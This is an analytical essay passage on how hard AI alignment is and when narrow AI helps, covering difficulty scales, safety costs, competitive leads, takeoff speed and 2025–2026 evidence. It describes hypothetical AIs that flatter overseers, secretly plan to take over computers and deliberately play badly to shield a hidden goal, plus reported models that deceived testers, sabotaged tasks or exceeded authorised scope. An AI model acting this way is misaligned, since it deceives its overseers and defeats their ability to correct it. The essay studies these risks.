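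Sammy Martin proposed a finer scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), building on a thread by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Each level names the method that would be enough to align an AI powerful enough to transform the world, and later methods usually build on earlier ones. The last column of the table adds what each level seems to imply for narrow AI:

| Level | What would be enough | Implication for narrow AI |
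|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without reckless goals | Almost no safety to gain, so general AI is better |
| 2 | Careful training on people's ratings of the AI's behaviour | General AI is still better, except where misuse is the main worry |
| 3 | Adding ratings by other AIs to cover unusual cases | Some gain on jobs with few unusual cases |
| 4 | Methods that let people supervise work they could not judge alone | Useful where a program or an expert can check the results directly |
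| 5 | The same, improved by AI research assistants | Useful for parts of the research that need little general knowledge |
| 6 | Tools that detect deception inside the network | Valuable if the system lacks the knowledge that deception requires |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Worth a large loss of usefulness, and helpful for containment |
| 8 | A theory of how AI generalises, worked out in advance | Safe only if passively safe, so mainly a support for a halt |
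| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning | Weak tools could help people look for the replacement |
| 10 | Nothing | Weak tools are all that people can safely have |

Narrowness therefore seems to help most in the middle of the scale. At the bottom, developers can solve the same problem more easily in other ways. From level 8 upwards, Martin assumes a "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's term for a sudden jump in ability and generality that makes earlier safety methods useless. After such a jump, the system would no longer be narrow, so its developers could not rely on its limited knowledge to keep it safe.

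*How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up from 2024, illustrates the middle levels with invented systems. At level 4 or 5, an assistant called Helper tells the truth whenever somebody could quickly catch it lying. But when a user asks how a new policy will affect the budget deficit, which no expert can work out, it gives the answer its overseer would like. At level 6, a system called Planner writes excellent factory schedules but secretly studies the factory's network security, waiting until it is certain it can take over more computers. At level 7, a chess program has a hidden goal of keeping as many pawns as possible. When training begins to weaken this goal, the program deliberately plays badly in other ways so that training will correct those moves instead.

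Planner couldn't study network security if it knew only about machines and deadlines. The chess program's trick requires it to know how its own training works, which isn't part of chess, and hoarding pawns would harm nobody. Helper's fault is harder to prevent by limiting what a system knows, because a narrow economic forecaster could also learn to give popular answers if its training rewarded them.

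According to the same article, agents that learn by pursuing a single score seem likely to be harder to align than agents built from language models, whose reasoning people can follow more easily. Many of the strongest narrow systems, including AlphaGo, learned largely from a score. A powerful narrow system trained this way could therefore be harder to align than a general language model.

Stephen McAleese suggested separating two questions that the scale combines: how difficult a task people need AI to perform, and how complex the feedback must be for an AI to perform it as intended. The 2024 article rejects this because people's answers to the two questions tend to be correlated. Someone who thinks alignment is hard expects other people's AIs to be more dangerous, so they want a more powerful AI to stop them. At one extreme, people hope that automated computer security and better training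 methods will be enough. At the other, people think they need self-copying nanotechnology and expect any AI that can build it to resist ordinary supervision.

This probably explains why pessimists reject narrow tools so firmly, but it describes people's opinions and may not be true of the world. If governments had agreed on a halt, a program that finds hidden chips might be enough to enforce it even if alignment were nearly impossible. McAleese's separation is therefore more useful for judging narrow AI.

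### The price of a safer system

The difficulty of alignment also affects how much a safe system costs. In a discussion of limited AI, Christiano told Yudkowsky that the bar should be much higher. He thought a safe AI that cost ten times as much as an unsafe one to do the same work might be useful but would not solve the larger problem, because people would need very good coordination to keep others from using the cheaper AI. He considered keeping the efficiency gap small much more important than guaranteeing that the system would stay safe if it suddenly became infinitely powerful.

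He suspected they disagreed because they expected different takeoff speeds. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that the leader may briefly have a system no rival can match. The leader could then afford a safe design that cost ten times as much as a less safe one, at least for one decisive task. In a slow takeoff, several developers have similar systems for years, and any developer that chooses the more expensive design has to compete with the others.

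Christiano pointed out that assuming a fast takeoff may be less cautious here, because it makes safety measures look workable even if they require large sacrifices. People often consider the assumption cautious because a fast takeoff leaves less time to solve problems. Christiano suggested planning for an intelligence explosion or fierce competition wherever either would be inconvenient. Yudkowsky agreed that which limited AIs are relevant seems to depend on takeoff speed, and said he would have to mention this in the definition.

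Narrow systems sometimes cost no more than general ones, as AlphaFold shows. They cost more when people want a whole job done. A company that uses separate tools for design, testing and purchasing has to pay someone to connect them, whereas a rival can give all of the work to one agent.

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author describe the conflict mathematically in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. In their model, each developer divides its spending between safety, which affects the chance of a disaster, and performance, which affects how well it competes. A developer that spends more on safety therefore becomes less competitive, and its rivals also benefit if it avoids a disaster.

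The resources needed to make AI safe may change as AI improves. People who talk about "solving" alignment imagine devoting a lot of resources to it until they have a solution and very few afterwards. People who talk about a "safety tax" imagine devoting a roughly constant share forever. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats both as special cases of a requirement that depends on how capable the technology is. In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt adds that automated research could change the world before more powerful systems arrive, so speeding up beneficial applications may be an especially effective strategy. A narrow tool that reduced the resources needed to secure later systems would not have to compete with those systems itself.

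### How much safety a lead can buy

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead for safety. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress at which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a safe design that needs ten times as much computation sets its developer back by about two years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). A developer with a six-month lead could accept at most about 1.7 times as much computation (√3) before its rivals caught up, and one with a three-month lead about 1.3 times as much. Cheaper chips and growing budgets would raise these limits, but probably not to ten times.

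Nobody is known to have a two-year lead. Scher estimated that the United States was about six months ahead of China in 2025. Late that year, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and retrain, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

More recent scores still show a gap. Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026), gives Anthropic's model 58 on an index that combines several benchmarks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), Xiaomi claims 46.3 for its best open model. This 12-point difference doesn't convert directly into months. The gap may also be larger than the scores show, because companies sometimes don't release their best models.

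The lag of open models matters especially for defence. Once a dangerous ability appears in a model that people can download, the original developer can't withdraw it or limit who uses it. If the lag is three to six months, a defensive tool has about that long to reach the people who need it. That might be enough time to fix a few widely used programs, but it is far too little to enhance human intelligence or emulate brains with narrow tools.

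### Living with other people's AIs

Competition remains a danger even if alignment is easy. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because their owners like power and because obedience seems easier to train than good values. If takeoff is fairly slow, these systems will not be able to build machines that melt the world's GPUs. Their owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor everybody closely. They might hesitate, because this could fail or start a nuclear war. Meanwhile, more and more people would acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, until somebody ordered one to hide, grow stronger and attack.

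A commenter thought this was contradictory, because if whoever attacks first will probably win, a well-meaning group could also attack first, so a pivotal act can't be that difficult. Herd answered that it might be possible but bloody, and that ruthless people would be more willing than decent ones to order it. After the discussion, he thought the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act despite the risk. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits and use as little force as possible.

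Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion but worries more about AIs that nobody controls. In Herd's summary of the argument, a misaligned AGI might attack before people had properly secured their networks and institutions, perhaps by setting off a full nuclear exchange. One careful laboratory with an aligned AI would not be enough, because it would also have to protect the world from everyone else's failures. Herd finds such an attack less likely because he expects developers to succeed in making AIs follow instructions.

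Both arguments assume that attacking is easier than defending. Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, says people would need a pre-emptive pivotal act only if AI-driven conflict favoured either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and was fought with a technology that somebody could develop cheaply or secretly. Tyre thinks these conditions are likely to hold because of adverse selection, which presumably means that an attacker can choose whichever possible weapon is hardest to stop.

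If defence turns out to be easier, narrow AI looks much better. People could protect themselves with secure software, fast vaccine production and monitoring, without having to stop every dangerous project. Each tool would need to be good at only one thing, but together they would have to cover every serious form of attack, including some nobody has thought of. Finding those may take a more general AI.

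The first attacks might also be fairly weak. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) points out that a misaligned AI might attempt a takeover despite a low chance of success if it expected people to shut it down anyway. It might also try because it overestimated its abilities. Modest defences could stop such an attempt, and the failure might persuade governments to act before a stronger AI made another. Narrow tools will be more useful the weaker these early attacks are.

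### If change is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They accept that AI methods can improve quickly, but argue that turning the methods into products, testing them and reorganising work are all slow.

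AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it has taken them more than two decades because crashes are dangerous. Safety tests can also be misleading. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

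If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have many chances to correct their mistakes. In the worked example, *v* would be high, so people would lose little if a safe tool was not pivotal. Small improvements would also have time to add up, as the gradualists hope.

However, most of the delays they describe affect customers who obey the law and worry about mistakes. An AI company can start using a new model in its own research immediately, and a criminal doesn't need a hospital's approval to use AI against it. An AI that escaped during testing could do harm before it went on sale. The delays also affect defensive tools, because a security patch protects a hospital only after someone installs it. Slow adoption could therefore give attackers an advantage while making the overall economy look reassuringly normal.

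### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, developers have generally rated the risk from misaligned models as low. One of the most detailed assessments was Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. It described the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with that overall judgement.

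Anthropic gave two main reasons. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and it thought the model couldn't carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. The first reason is evidence about alignment, but the second means only that the model was below the danger threshold with Anthropic's precautions in place. We can't infer much from that about how hard it will be to align stronger systems.

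Experiments also suggest that training can greatly reduce failures that people know how to measure. The AI agents in Chen's study did this for ten kinds of failure in small models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on training OpenAI's o3 to follow explicit rules against deceiving people. In their tests, o3 lied, secretly sabotaged its task or took some other covert action in about 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent after it. But the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

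In an earlier test, Apollo told OpenAI's o1-preview to put a given goal, economic growth, above everything else. In one case, the model reasoned that it should choose the strategy its testers wanted so that they would deploy it and it could then work towards that goal. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* places this behaviour at about level 4 but treats it as limited evidence, because the testers had given the model the goal and left out many ordinary safeguards.

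The evidence on the other side became stronger in 2026. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. A lack of money or incentive probably doesn't explain the failure, since OpenAI is one of the best-funded AI developers and had a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. The failure is also directly relevant to plans to limit a general AI to one task.

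The same event is also somewhat encouraging, because OpenAI noticed the problem before releasing the model and was willing to give up the release. Developers would act this way if they could measure misalignment well and were willing to make sacrifices for safety. A company with a smaller lead or weaker tests might have released the model anyway.

This evidence counts against the lowest levels of Martin's scale, at least for the most capable agents, but it doesn't show how far up the scale the true difficulty lies. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds a very powerful AI. A method that removes only the visible signs of a problem would produce the same test results as one that solved it.

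The evidence also does not show whether generality or power is to blame, and the worked example depends on which it is. The models that deceived their testers or exceeded their authority were all general models. AlphaFold has done neither, but it also has no long-term tasks and no freedom to choose its actions, so its good record may have nothing to do with its narrow knowledge. A fairer comparison would give two agents the same engineering job and the same freedom to act, after training one of them on data with nearly everything about people and computer security removed. If the filtered agent did the job equally well but broke its limits much less often, developers would have a good reason to prefer narrow systems. They would need another way to make agents safe if it broke those limits just as often.
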